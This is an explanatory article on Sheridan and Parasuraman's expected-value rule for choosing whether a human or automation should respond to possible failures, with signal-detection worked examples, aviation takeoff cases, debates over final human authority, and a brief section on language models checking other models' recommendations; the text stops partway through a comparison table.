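# Sheridan and Parasuraman's expected-value analysis of human versus automated response to failures

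## The choice between a person and a machine when something may have failed

The expected-value analysis of human versus automated response to failures is a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should judge if something has failed and act on that judgment. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman published it in 2000 as part of human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. To use it, a designer needs to know how often failures happen, how often the person and the machine each miss one or raise a false alarm, and how much each outcome matters.

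Long before a flight, someone has to decide whether the pilot or a computer will judge how to respond to an engine-failure alert during takeoff. The standard procedure is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and otherwise to continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains why the decision is difficult even though the procedure is simple. The sensor can give a false alert, and a blown tyre, a bird strike or an engine fire can produce symptoms much like those of an engine failure. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what it means and begin to stop. Stopping when the aircraft should continue and continuing when it should stop can both have serious consequences.

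Sheridan was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known for studying how people supervise automatic machinery. Parasuraman was a psychologist who directed the Cognitive Science Laboratory at the Catholic University of America. Their joint paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), gives a simple analytical criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure. It also discusses limiting cases and alternatives to expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) considers the wider question of which functions to automate and how far. Its main test of a design is how the automation affects the people who work with it.

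### Function allocation before 2000

Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. The best-known aid to that decision was a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 for a report on air navigation and traffic control. It was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People were listed as better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were listed as better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which included computation) and doing many things at once. The list compared people with the machines of the 1950s, and some of it is now out of date,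 such as the claim that people are better at storing large amounts of information.

The list belongs to one of three traditional strategies that the systems engineer William Rouse distinguished in 1991, according to Inagaki. In comparison allocation, designers assign each function to whichever agent performs it better. In leftover allocation, they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. In economic allocation, they automate a function only if that costs less than employing someone to do it.

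None of the three methods helps much in deciding who should respond to the engine warning. Leftover allocation assigns the judgement to a computer if anyone can build one that makes it, even badly. Economic allocation compares the price of equipment with wages and ignores the consequences of a wrong decision on the runway. Comparison allocation does consider performance, but the Fitts list favours the pilot for the pattern perception and judgement needed to tell a bird strike from an engine failure, and the computer for the speed needed to do so within two seconds. The list gives no way to weigh these advantages against each other.

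Price in 1985 and Sharit in 1997 objected that the Fitts list was too general and had no numbers. The expected-value rule addresses the lack of numbers. Instead of relying on the broad claim that people have better judgement, the designer supplies error rates for a particular pilot and computer on a particular task, and weights them by what is at stake.

The numbers are still hard to get. Sheridan wrote in 2002 that using the Fitts list requires data specific to the context, and that such data are mostly unavailable. The same difficulty applies to the error rates in the rule. In the same discussion, drawing on an argument Jordan made in 1963, Sheridan proposed dropping the comparison of human with machine but keeping the facts about what each does best, since the two complement each other. This proposal is somewhat at odds with the rule, which consists of such a comparison. The two positions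 are easier to reconcile if the rule is for narrow tasks in which either the human or the machine must make the final decision.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The rule shares its vocabulary with signal detection theory. Engineers developed the theory to measure how well electronic receivers pick radio signals out of noise, and psychologists extended it to human observers in the 1950s. One attraction is that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock note in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000). The theory assumes that the event of interest is either present or absent and, in its usual form, that the observer answers yes or no, which gives four possible outcomes.

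| | Response | No response |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No failure** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates are enough to describe an agent's record. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of failures that get no response, so the hit rate is 1 − *m*. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of normal cases that trigger a response, so the correct rejection rate is 1 − *f*. Because the two rates have different denominators, the rule also needs the prior probability of failure, *p*, which is the probability that a case to be judged is a failure before anyone has seen any evidence.

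An agent can nearly always improve one of these rates by letting the other get worse. Suppose a monitor condenses its engine readings into a single score. In this invented example, healthy engines average 0 and failed engines average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some healthy engines score higher than some failed ones. An alarm that sounds above a score of 1 will miss about 16% of failures and go off for about 16% of healthy engines. With a stricter threshold of 2, false alarms fall to about 2%, but the monitor misses half of all failures. With a laxer threshold of 0.5, misses fall to about 7% and false alarms rise to about 31%.

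The monitor is equally good at telling the two kinds of engine apart in all three cases. Signal detection theorists call this ability sensitivity and measure it by the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, which is 2 in each case. Only the threshold differs. A pilot also has a threshold, though it can't be read directly. One error rate alone is therefore little help in judging which agent is better. A computer that misses fewer failures than the pilot may be no better at telling the engines apart. Its designers may just have set it to go off on weaker evidence, which also produces more false alarms.

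### Degrees of automation

Designers also have more than two options. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation in 1978, and a simplified version that Sheridan gave in 1992 runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
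6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then always reports to the person.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer acts entirely alone.

Up to level 5 the person keeps final authority, because the computer takes no action without consent. From level 6 upwards it can act even if the person does nothing. Inagaki gives two examples from aviation. The collision avoidance system in airliners is at level 4, because it tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close, but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre and may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. A ground collision system for combat aircraft is at level 6, because it first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

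Sheridan and Parasuraman intended their method for comparing one mode of automation with another, as well as a person with a machine. A designer could therefore treat a level 4 and a level 6 version of the same system as two candidates, each with its own error rates. Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the scale in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They question whether existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and whether frameworks of this kind offer useful input to design. Their criticism has little effect on the expected-value rule, because the rule uses the error rates of a particular arrangement and not its number on the scale.

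### When an engine has only partly failed

The table of four outcomes has no category for a partial failure, such as an engine that loses a fifth of its thrust. A pilot who carries on has committed a miss if an engineer scores the event as a failure, but has made a correct rejection if the engineer scores it as normal.

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this problem in the next issue of *Human Factors* after the one that published the expected-value rule, and thanked Sheridan for comments on a draft. Their main example comes from air traffic control. Under the American rule they use, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers do not treat these limits as sharp. When many aircraft are climbing and descending, a pair 8 miles apart may call for urgent action, while a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise may cause no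 particular concern.

Their solution borrows from fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category to a degree. Each event receives a value *s* between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is a signal. In their illustration, a collision has an *s* of 1, a pair of aircraft exactly 5 miles apart has 0.9, a pair 10 miles apart has 0.5, and beyond about 20 miles the value is 0. The response receives a value *r* on the same scale. A single event can then belong partly to several of the four outcomes. Its degree of hit is the smaller of *s* and *r*, and its degree of correct rejection is the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*. If the response is too weak, the degree of miss is *s* − *r*, and if it is too strong, the degree of false alarm is *r* − *s*.

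The four values always add up to 1. If *s* and *r* can only be 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary table.

Suppose engineers rate the weakened engine at *s* = 0.6. A pilot who stops (*r* = 1) scores 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. A pilot who carries on as normal (*r* = 0) scores 0.6 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct rejection. Over many events, the miss rate is the sum of the misses divided by the sum of the *s* values, and the false alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values.

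The pilot's record might also include two more takeoffs, again with invented numbers: a complete engine failure (*s* = 1), for which the pilot stopped, and a trivial fluctuation (*s* = 0.1), which the pilot ignored. If the pilot also stopped for the weakened engine, the fuzzy miss rate is 0.1/1.7, or about 6%, and the fuzzy false alarm rate is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. An analyst who used the ordinary table and called everything above 0.5 a failure would find no errors. With the line at 0.7, the same three decisions would give a false alarm rate of 50%. An agent's error rates therefore depend partly on where the analyst draws the line, and two agents are comparable only if the line is the same for both.

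The method has limits, several of which Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the function that turns thrust into *s* is partly a judgement, and they do not claim that their formulas are the best possible. The method also penalises stop-or-go decisions, because no all-or-nothing response can match an *s* of 0.6, and the penalty grows as *s* approaches 0.5. An operator who gets more borderline cases will therefore look worse than one who gets clear ones. If designers let the computer handle the obvious failures and leave the ambiguous ones to the pilot, the pilot's error rates will rise for that reason alone.

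Putting fuzzy rates into the expected-value rule also assumes that missing a 0.6 failure is 0.6 times as bad as missing a complete one. This is unlikely to hold for takeoff, since an aircraft may climb safely after losing some thrust but be unable to climb after losing slightly more. Where the consequences jump like this, the rule probably works better with a sharp definition of failure, set at the jump, than with a graded one. A graded definition is more useful where trouble builds slowly, as when a power plant's core temperature drifts upwards, because *s* can then rise over time.

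### What counts as a failure of the automation

The monitor can fail as well as the engine, and researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that definitions have been either too narrow or too broad, and that both kinds limit what models of human performance can explain. According to Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, the narrowest definition counts only failures of the support system itself, while the broadest counts any misconception a person has about the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson propose three categories instead: elementary failures of the automation, breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, and systemic automation failures. In their aviation examples of systemic failures, the automation worked as designed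 but received inaccurate data from another part of the system that had failed. One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a sensor failed and Boeing had not drawn enough attention to the new automation and how it would behave.

The definition affects the rule because it determines which errors go into *m* and *f*. Suppose a takeoff monitor never errs on sound data, but its sensor sends it a false reading on one normal takeoff in a thousand, setting off the alarm each time. The monitor's false alarm rate is zero under the narrow definition, which attributes the fault to the sensor, but 0.001 if systemic failures are included. The rule should use 0.001, because the aircraft brakes on the runway whether the fault lies with the monitor or the sensor. Laboratory tests that use only clean data would make the machine look better than it will be in service.

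Some of the replies to Skraaning and Jamieson shift attention away from classifying failures. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), accepts that automation can perform as designed and still end in a safety event, but holds that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing. Cooke objects that Skraaning and Jamieson left human and organisational slips out of their account of the problems that automation causes, since confusing design or poor training may be behind such slips. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, take a more empirical approach and classify causes, conditions and effects using records of what went wrong in about 450 deployments of an underwater robot.

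Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that a classification is necessary for progress in safety, though it might help with testing. Chiou says failure implies falling drastically short of an expected standard, which leaves open who sets the standard and who judges whether the system has met it. The labels can also affect who is blamed after an accident. "Automation failure" directs investigators to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator, while the organisation that put the two together may escape attention. The expected-value rule has a similar problem. If a pilot brakes too late because the alert was confusing, an analyst has to count the error against either the pilot or the machine, and that choice can change which has the higher expected value.

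## The expected-value rule, derived and worked through

If the pilot raises fewer false alarms but the computer misses fewer failures, error rates alone do not show which should judge the engine warning. The expected-value rule puts both kinds of error on one scale. Sheridan and Parasuraman assume that the prior probability of failure and the value of each outcome are the same whoever decides, so only the error rates differ. We can reconstruct the rule from these quantities in a few lines of algebra, though the notation and illustrative numerical examples here are not theirs.

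### Deriving the rule

Let B_hit be the benefit of a hit, C_miss the cost of a miss, B_cr the benefit of a correct rejection and C_fa the cost of a false alarm. An agent with miss rate m and false alarm rate f has the expected value

EV = p[(1 − m)B_hit − m C_miss] + (1 − p)[(1 − f)B_cr − f C_fa]

The first bracket is the average result when there is a failure, and the second is the average result when there is none. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in m and f gives

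EV = p B_hit + (1 − p)B_cr − p m(B_hit + C_miss) − (1 − p)f(B_cr + C_fa)

The first two terms are what an agent that never erred would achieve, and the last two are what this agent loses through its errors. A miss both loses the designer the benefit of catching the failure and adds the damage the failure does, so the failure stake, S_F, is the sum B_hit + C_miss. Likewise, the normal-case stake, S_N, is B_cr + C_fa.

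The terms for the perfect agent are identical for the human (H) and the automation (A), so they cancel when one expected value is subtracted from the other:

EV_A − EV_H = p(m_H − m_A)S_F + (1 − p)(f_H − f_A)S_N

The designer should automate when this is positive. Only the ratio of S_F to S_N affects the sign, so the designer needs to judge only how many times worse it is to get a failure wrong than to get a normal case wrong, and doesn't have to put a price on an aircraft or a life.

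The usual difficult case is a machine that misses less than the person but raises more false alarms. The condition for automating can then be rearranged as

(m_H − m_A)/(f_A − f_H) > [(1 − p)/p] × (S_N/S_F)

The left side is the machine's advantage on misses divided by its disadvantage on false alarms. In signal detection theory, the right side is also the threshold that maximizes a single observer's expected value. The observer should respond when the evidence is more than that many times as likely under a failure as under normal conditions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a similar criterion to calculate how a person should respond once a machine has given its classification.

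### A worked example

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure. The human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases. The machine misses 2% and raises a false alarm in 1%. Over a million cases they would make these errors:

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 1,000 failures | 200 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 999,000 normal cases | 999 | 9,990 |

The machine avoids 180 misses and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 50 for each miss avoided. It is therefore the better choice only if S_F is more than about 50 times S_N. The rearranged rule gives the same answer, since 0.18/0.009 is 20 and 999/20 is 49.95.

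With S_F at 60 times S_N, the human's errors add up to 12,999 units of S_N per million cases and the machine's to 11,190, so the machine is better. With S_F at 40 times S_N, the totals are 8,999 and 10,790, so the human is better. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. The human is right in 99.9% of cases and the machine in 99.0%, so a designer who compared accuracy would choose the human however serious a missed failure was.

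The crossover at 50 also depends on how the machine's threshold is set. Suppose the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, as it did for the engine monitor described earlier. The machine's error rates then imply a separation of about 4.4 standard deviations between its curves, compared with 3.9 for the human. If engineers raised the machine's threshold until its false alarm rate fell to the human's 0.1%, its miss rate would rise to about 10%. The machine would then have the same false alarm rate as the human and half the miss rate, so it would be the better choice whatever the stakes.

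Designers should therefore set the machine's threshold to suit the consequences of its errors before comparing it with a human. At 60 to 1, the best threshold gives a miss rate of about 6% and a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. This reduces the loss due to the machine's errors from 11,190 units to about 6,000. The calculation assumes that the evidence follows the bell curves, but real evidence may not, particularly in the tails, where such strict thresholds lie.

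### Limiting cases

If one agent has both the lower miss rate and the lower false alarm rate, it has the higher expected value for any stakes and any prior probability of failure. The designer then needs to know only which agent has the lower rates.

If the two agents have the same false alarm rate or the same miss rate, the one with the lower rate of the other error is better. The stakes still matter when deciding whether the improvement is worth paying for. Cutting misses from 20% to 2% prevents 180 missed failures per million cases when p is 0.001, but fewer than one when p is one in a million.

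When failures are very rare, the better choice is whichever agent raises fewer false alarms, because nearly every case is a chance to raise one. With the error rates of the worked example, the machine is better than the human only if S_F is more than 50 times S_N when one case in 1,000 is a failure, 500 times when it is one in 10,000, and about 50,000 times when it is one in a million. At one in a million it may be best to have neither, because the human is better than never responding only if S_F is more than about 1,250 times S_N, and the machine only if it is more than about 10,200 times. The rule only compares the human with the machine, so a designer has to check separately whether either is better than never responding.

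The probability of failure, p, depends on which cases the agent judges. Few takeoffs involve an engine failure, but a pilot who judges only when an alert sounds may face a real failure in a large share of cases. If half of the alerts were real, (1 − p)/p would be 1 instead of several thousand or more. The error rates must then also come from takeoffs with an alert, because combining a prior for alerts with a false alarm rate for all takeoffs would give a meaningless result.

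### Criteria other than expected value

A designer may have reasons not to rely on an average. A standard alternative in decision theory is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

Minimax cannot choose between the pilot and the computer for the engine warning when it is applied to single outcomes, because the worst outcome is a missed failure and both can miss one. Minimax is more useful when the prior probability of failure, p, is unknown. An agent's expected loss per case, p m S_F + (1 − p)f S_N, is linear in p, so its largest value is either f S_N, when nothing ever fails (p = 0), or m S_F, when everything does (p = 1).

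In the worked example, the human's worst loss is 0.20 S_F and the machine's is 0.02 S_F, as long as S_F is at least half of S_N. Minimax therefore selects the machine even if a miss and a false alarm matter equally, whereas the expected-value rule requires S_F to be 50 times S_N. The gap is this large because minimax compares the two agents as if every engine fails. A designer who knows that failures are rare would be ignoring that knowledge. Applying minimax to a plausible range of p is more reasonable. If p is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 and S_F is 60 times S_N, the worst case for both agents is 1 in 500, where the machine's expected loss is about half the human's. The designer would choose the machine, although the human would do better at 1 in 2,000.

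Another approach is to set a limit on the false-alarm rate and choose the agent that misses the fewest failures within it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses this criterion in a model of people and automated checkers looking for errors. Without the limit, as the paper points out, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. In the worked example, both agents meet a limit of 1%, and the machine misses fewer failures. If the limit is 0.1%, only the human qualifies, unless engineers retune the machine.

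This criterion suits a workplace that can handle only so many alarms, such as a maintenance crew with time for ten inspections a day. It also lets people avoid stating the stakes explicitly, which may be part of its appeal. But anyone who sets the false-alarm limit at 0.1% when 1% was possible has accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

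### The missing data

The most practical objection to the rule is that designers rarely have the numbers it requires. Harold Price warned in 1985 that function allocation methods assumed that designers had large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. He wrote that such data did not exist and "probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quote this passage and think later decades have proved it right. They also point out that little of the existing research concerns professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of the effects of automation had participants who were not students.

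Sheridan took the problem seriously before and after the 2000 paper. In 1997 he organised and chaired a debate on the motion that dividing functions between people and machines "can never be done on a rational basis". Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued against it (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998, *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*). In 2002 Sheridan remarked that context-dependent data are mostly unavailable. He went further in a commentary on the engineer David Kaber's article about levels of automation, arguing that a science of function allocation for system design "may be an unachievable objective" (extracts printed by EE World Online). He expected the overall design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

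In the worked example, too little failure data can leave the choice between human and machine unsettled. With S_F at 60 times S_N, the machine is better if its miss rate is 2%, but the human is better once that rate passes 5%. Suppose engineers stage 30 failures and the machine catches all of them. A machine that misses 9.5% of failures would still do this about one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the test cannot exclude a miss rate nearly twice the 5% threshold.

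Ruling out a machine miss rate of 5% would take 59 staged failures without a miss, and a machine with a true miss rate of 2% would detect all 59 only about 30% of the time. The human's miss rate is no easier to establish. The choice also reverses if the human misses less than 17% of failures instead of 20%, and a pilot who misses 6 out of 30 in a simulator could plausibly have a true miss rate from 8% to 39%.

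A defender of the rule can reply that it shows which of the unknown numbers matter. At 60 to 1, the choice would reverse if the machine's false alarm rate rose only from 1% to about 1.2%, but normal cases are plentiful, and records of 20,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. The money should go on staging failures. If S_F were 1,000 times S_N instead, the machine would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached 19%, and the original 30 staged failures would be enough.

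Some workplaces do have adequate numbers. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of an alert that tells a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and cleaning can begin. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. Inspecting an empty container costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 750 shekels for inspecting and about 0.15 for cleaning. The operator should start cleaning after every alert, even one that seems false. With these costs, inspection would be worthwhile only if the chance of remaining milk were above about 13%, so a rough estimate of the alert's reliability is enough.

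The objection is strongest when the choice is close and failures are too rare or too dangerous to observe many of them. It is also strong early in design, before there is a machine to test. Jamieson and Skraaning, borrowing Sheridan's comparison with a bridge builder, accept that engineers have to start from subjective intuitions and bring in objective tools later. Engineers can use the rule this way, starting with guesses and then measuring the quantities that turn out to decide the result.

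### Whose values set the stakes

S_F and S_N are partly value judgements, so better measurement would not fully determine them. A diagnosis can eventually be shown to be right or wrong, but a recommendation to treat also depends on how bad an unneeded treatment is compared with an untreated illness. A computer aid may use different weights for these two outcomes than a physician would.

Suppose the aid's designers consider the right decision 20 times as important for a sick patient as for a healthy one, while the physician considers it 5 times as important. Treatment has the higher expected value when the probability of illness is above S_N/(S_N + S_F). This threshold is about 5% for the aid and 17% for the physician. For a patient with a 10% chance of being ill, the aid will recommend treatment and the physician will advise against it, even though both use the same probability of illness.

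Over many patients, the physician will have more misses and fewer false alarms than the aid. A hospital that applies the rule with the aid's stakes will tend to find the physician too reluctant to treat, while one that uses the physician's stakes will tend to find that the aid treats too readily. Either way, part of the apparent difference in ability comes from a disagreement about the stakes of surgery.

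One reply is that the rule at least makes the disagreement visible. Analysts can publish the crossover ratio and leave judging the stakes to the people responsible for the decision, who may not need to agree on an exact figure. In the worked example, someone who puts the ratio at 100 and someone who puts it at 1,000 should both choose the machine. Their disagreement would affect the choice only if their figures fell on opposite sides of 50.

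This reply is persuasive, but it leaves open who should choose the ratio when it does matter. The hospital, the physician and the patient all have some claim to choose it. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The patient who has a needless operation and the patient whose illness goes untreated are usually different people, so averaging over both may not be a fair way to decide between them.

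### Language models that check other models' work

The same arithmetic appears in research on artificial intelligence. Some organizations use one language model to check the work of another, often together with a trace, the first model's own written account of its steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how the trace affects the checking. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a low price. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the reviews shown always included the evidence of the fault. The researchers varied only the trace and whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name.

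Without labels, adding a detailed trace cut the share of faulty recommendations that the checking models missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. The trace did little to help them tell good recommendations from bad, and mainly shifted their threshold toward rejection. Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, total errors rise from 202 to 300 if both kinds count equally. The detailed trace is worthwhile only if missing a faulty recommendation is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

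This compares two modes of one automated system, a use that Sheridan and Parasuraman foresaw. The figure of 15 depends on half of the recommendations being faulty. If only one in ten were faulty, (1 − p)/p would be 9 instead of 1, and a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad as a false alarm. The figure also depends on only four misses, which are 1.4% of 285 judgments (five models judging 19 faulty recommendations three times each). One or two misses more or fewer would move the break-even point considerably.

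The benefit of labelling the reviews depends less on the stakes. With the most elaborate trace, labels cut false alarms from 96% to 65% in the worst-affected model, and the checkers still caught at least 94% of faulty recommendations in every condition. The miss rates are therefore close to equal, and if they were exactly equal, the version with fewer false alarms would be better however harmful a miss is.

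## Sharing the decision and shifting authority under time pressure

The expected-value rule counts a response to a failure as a hit however late it comes. Parasuraman later pointed out that the analysis considered only the accuracy of responses. The rule also assumes that the designer permanently assigns the decision to either the human or the machine. Neither premise fits the engine warning well, because the pilot has only a second or two to respond and a computer could share the decision.

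If a late response is no worse than no response, designers can keep the rule and count late responses as misses. The human in the worked example responds to 80% of failures. If half of those responses came too late, the human's miss rate would rise from 20% to 60%, and the machine would be the better choice once S_F was about 16 times S_N, instead of 50 times.

Takeoff is harder to handle because a late response can be worse than none. A pilot who starts braking too late may run off the end of the runway in an aircraft that could have flown.

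### The rejected takeoff

The right response changes at V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. V1 is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and reach a height of 35 feet by the runway's end. In a paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a conference volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), Inagaki reports that pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000 and that about one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun. In 58% of these overruns, the pilot rejected the takeoff above V1. Continuing the takeoff, or stopping correctly, could have prevented 80% of all the overruns.

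The same paper models the expected loss from the decision once an alert has sounded, rather than the average loss over all takeoffs. The model accounts for false alerts, delays, misjudgements and pilots who hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed. After hesitating, a "trustful" pilot assumes that it has failed, and a "distrustful" pilot assumes that it is still working. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation.

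Far below V1, either kind of pilot does at least as well as the computer, so the pilot should decide. A plausible reason is that the pilot still has time to recognise some false alerts, while a computer that relied on the sensor would stop for all of them. Closer to V1, neither is always better, and the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is and how often it happens.

If an engine fails so close to V1 that not even the computer could begin to stop in time, expected loss is lowest when the computer has authority. The right action is to continue, but the pilot may not realise this, because the rule for failures before V1 is to stop. Inagaki's model allows the computer only to continue the takeoff here, not to abort it, on the ground that no pilot would accept a computer that braked while the pilot was trying to fly.

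In the 2003 chapter, Inagaki concludes that the pilot must have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer must have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these two cases, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki presented this in 2000 as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Because the proof is about a model, an airline would still need realistic costs and error rates to find the speed at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer.

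In the model, the distrustful pilot has a lower expected loss than the trustful one at every stage, so a pilot who keeps the decision and cannot tell whether the engine has failed should lean towards continuing.

One alternative to giving a computer authority is to improve the display. When the message "Engine failure" appears, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and go if it is above, and has almost no time to work out which applies. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, showed experimentally that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than the usual caution. They also argued that such advice may affect pilots' trust and self-confidence because it goes out of date so quickly, with "Abort" becoming dangerous advice once the aircraft passes V1.

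Inagaki reports that in a 1999 experiment with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with an improved display alone than when authority shifted between human and computer. The chapter gives no figures for the difference, so it is hard to say whether the gain would justify the extra complexity.

A second experiment, described in the Scerbo and Mouloua volume, tested shifting authority in a simulated heating plant. Thirty computer science students controlled a temperature by hand while dealing with leaking and broken pipes. The computer's warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. In one mode the computer could only warn and advise, while in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down by itself. The students had far more accidents when the computer could only advise, and the computer handled severe faults better than they did, even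 when its warnings were unreliable. But people handled small leaks more efficiently, especially when the warnings were reliable, and the results also supported keeping a person in control to avoid needless shutdowns.

### Who should have the final authority

Giving a computer authority that the pilot cannot take back conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, associated with Charles Billings and David Woods, that a human must always have the final say. That principle rules out level 6 and above on the ten-level scale.

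One reason for the principle is responsibility. Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, says that a human "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". If pilots have to answer for an accident, they have a strong claim to the power to prevent it. Another reason is that computers fail, through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. Inagaki points out that if a computer can take over by itself, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. A committee of the US National Research Council similarly favoured automating much of the gathering and analysis of information in air traffic control, but wanted human controllers to keep making most decisions.

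The main counterargument is that people are least able to use their authority when it matters most. Rouse wrote in 1988 that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Harris and colleagues found in 1993 that tired participants were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to. But in a 1991 study by Hancock and colleagues, participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to use automation.

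Sheridan argued against an absolute rule. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that it may be unwise to blame people for an accident merely because they had full authority, if they had too little time to use it. They compare a car that warns its driver when the vehicle in front brakes hard with one that applies the brakes itself. The warning prevents an accident only if the car detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then brakes in time. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response. If a car detected 95% of such emergencies and 70% of drivers responded to the warning in time, warnings would prevent about 67% of the accidents and automatic braking 95%.

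The warning system and the automatic braking system make the same number of mistakes on a clear road, but the braking mistakes are more serious because needless braking may cause a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning is annoying. A designer comparing them with the expected-value rule would therefore have to use a larger S_N for automatic braking.

Drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them doing what they want. Their compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel to resist the lane change, while still letting the driver override the system by pushing harder. This preserves the driver's final authority but allows some accidents when a driver overrides a correct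 intervention.

The fighter aircraft system that pulls up if the pilot ignores a warning is a different compromise. A pilot who pulls up hard enough keeps control. If the system required consent, it could not save a pilot who had lost consciousness. This seems the strongest kind of case against an absolute rule of human authority, because the system takes authority only from a pilot who is not exercising it.

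But the arrangement works only if there is time to warn the pilot and wait before the last moment when pulling up would succeed. Near V1 there may not be enough time. After the heating plant experiment, Inagaki proposed for cases like this a "level 6.5", in which the computer announces an action and then takes it, with no chance of a veto.

Inagaki describes two airliner crashes that show why the division of authority between pilots and automation matters. Near Cali in 1995, the pilots responded at once to a ground warning but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. Giving the automation the power to retract them could have prevented the crash. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot countered the pilot's inputs with stronger ones, and the pilot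 pushed harder. Because the pilot and autopilot were working against each other, the crash also shows that any scheme for shifting authority has to make clear whether the pilot or the automation has it.

Shifting authority can impair performance even when everyone knows who is in control. In 1995 Scallen and colleagues switched a tracking task between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Desmond, Hancock and Monette, in the Scerbo and Mouloua volume, had 40 people drive a simulator with and without automatic steering. Drivers who had to take over when the automation failed steered less accurately for the first 20 seconds than drivers already in control who met an equally strong gust of wind.

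### Letting both of them judge

A designer can also have both agents judge every case. One option is to respond if either the human or the machine detects a failure. Another is to respond only when the human confirms the machine's alarm. The table uses the error rates from the worked example, where one case in 1,000 is a failure, and assumes the two agents err independently. The last two columns give the expected loss per case, in units of S_N.

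| Arrangement | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Loss if S_F/S_N = 1,000 | Loss if S_F/S_N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20% | 0.1% | 0.201 | 0.0030 |
| Machine alone | 2% | 1% | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
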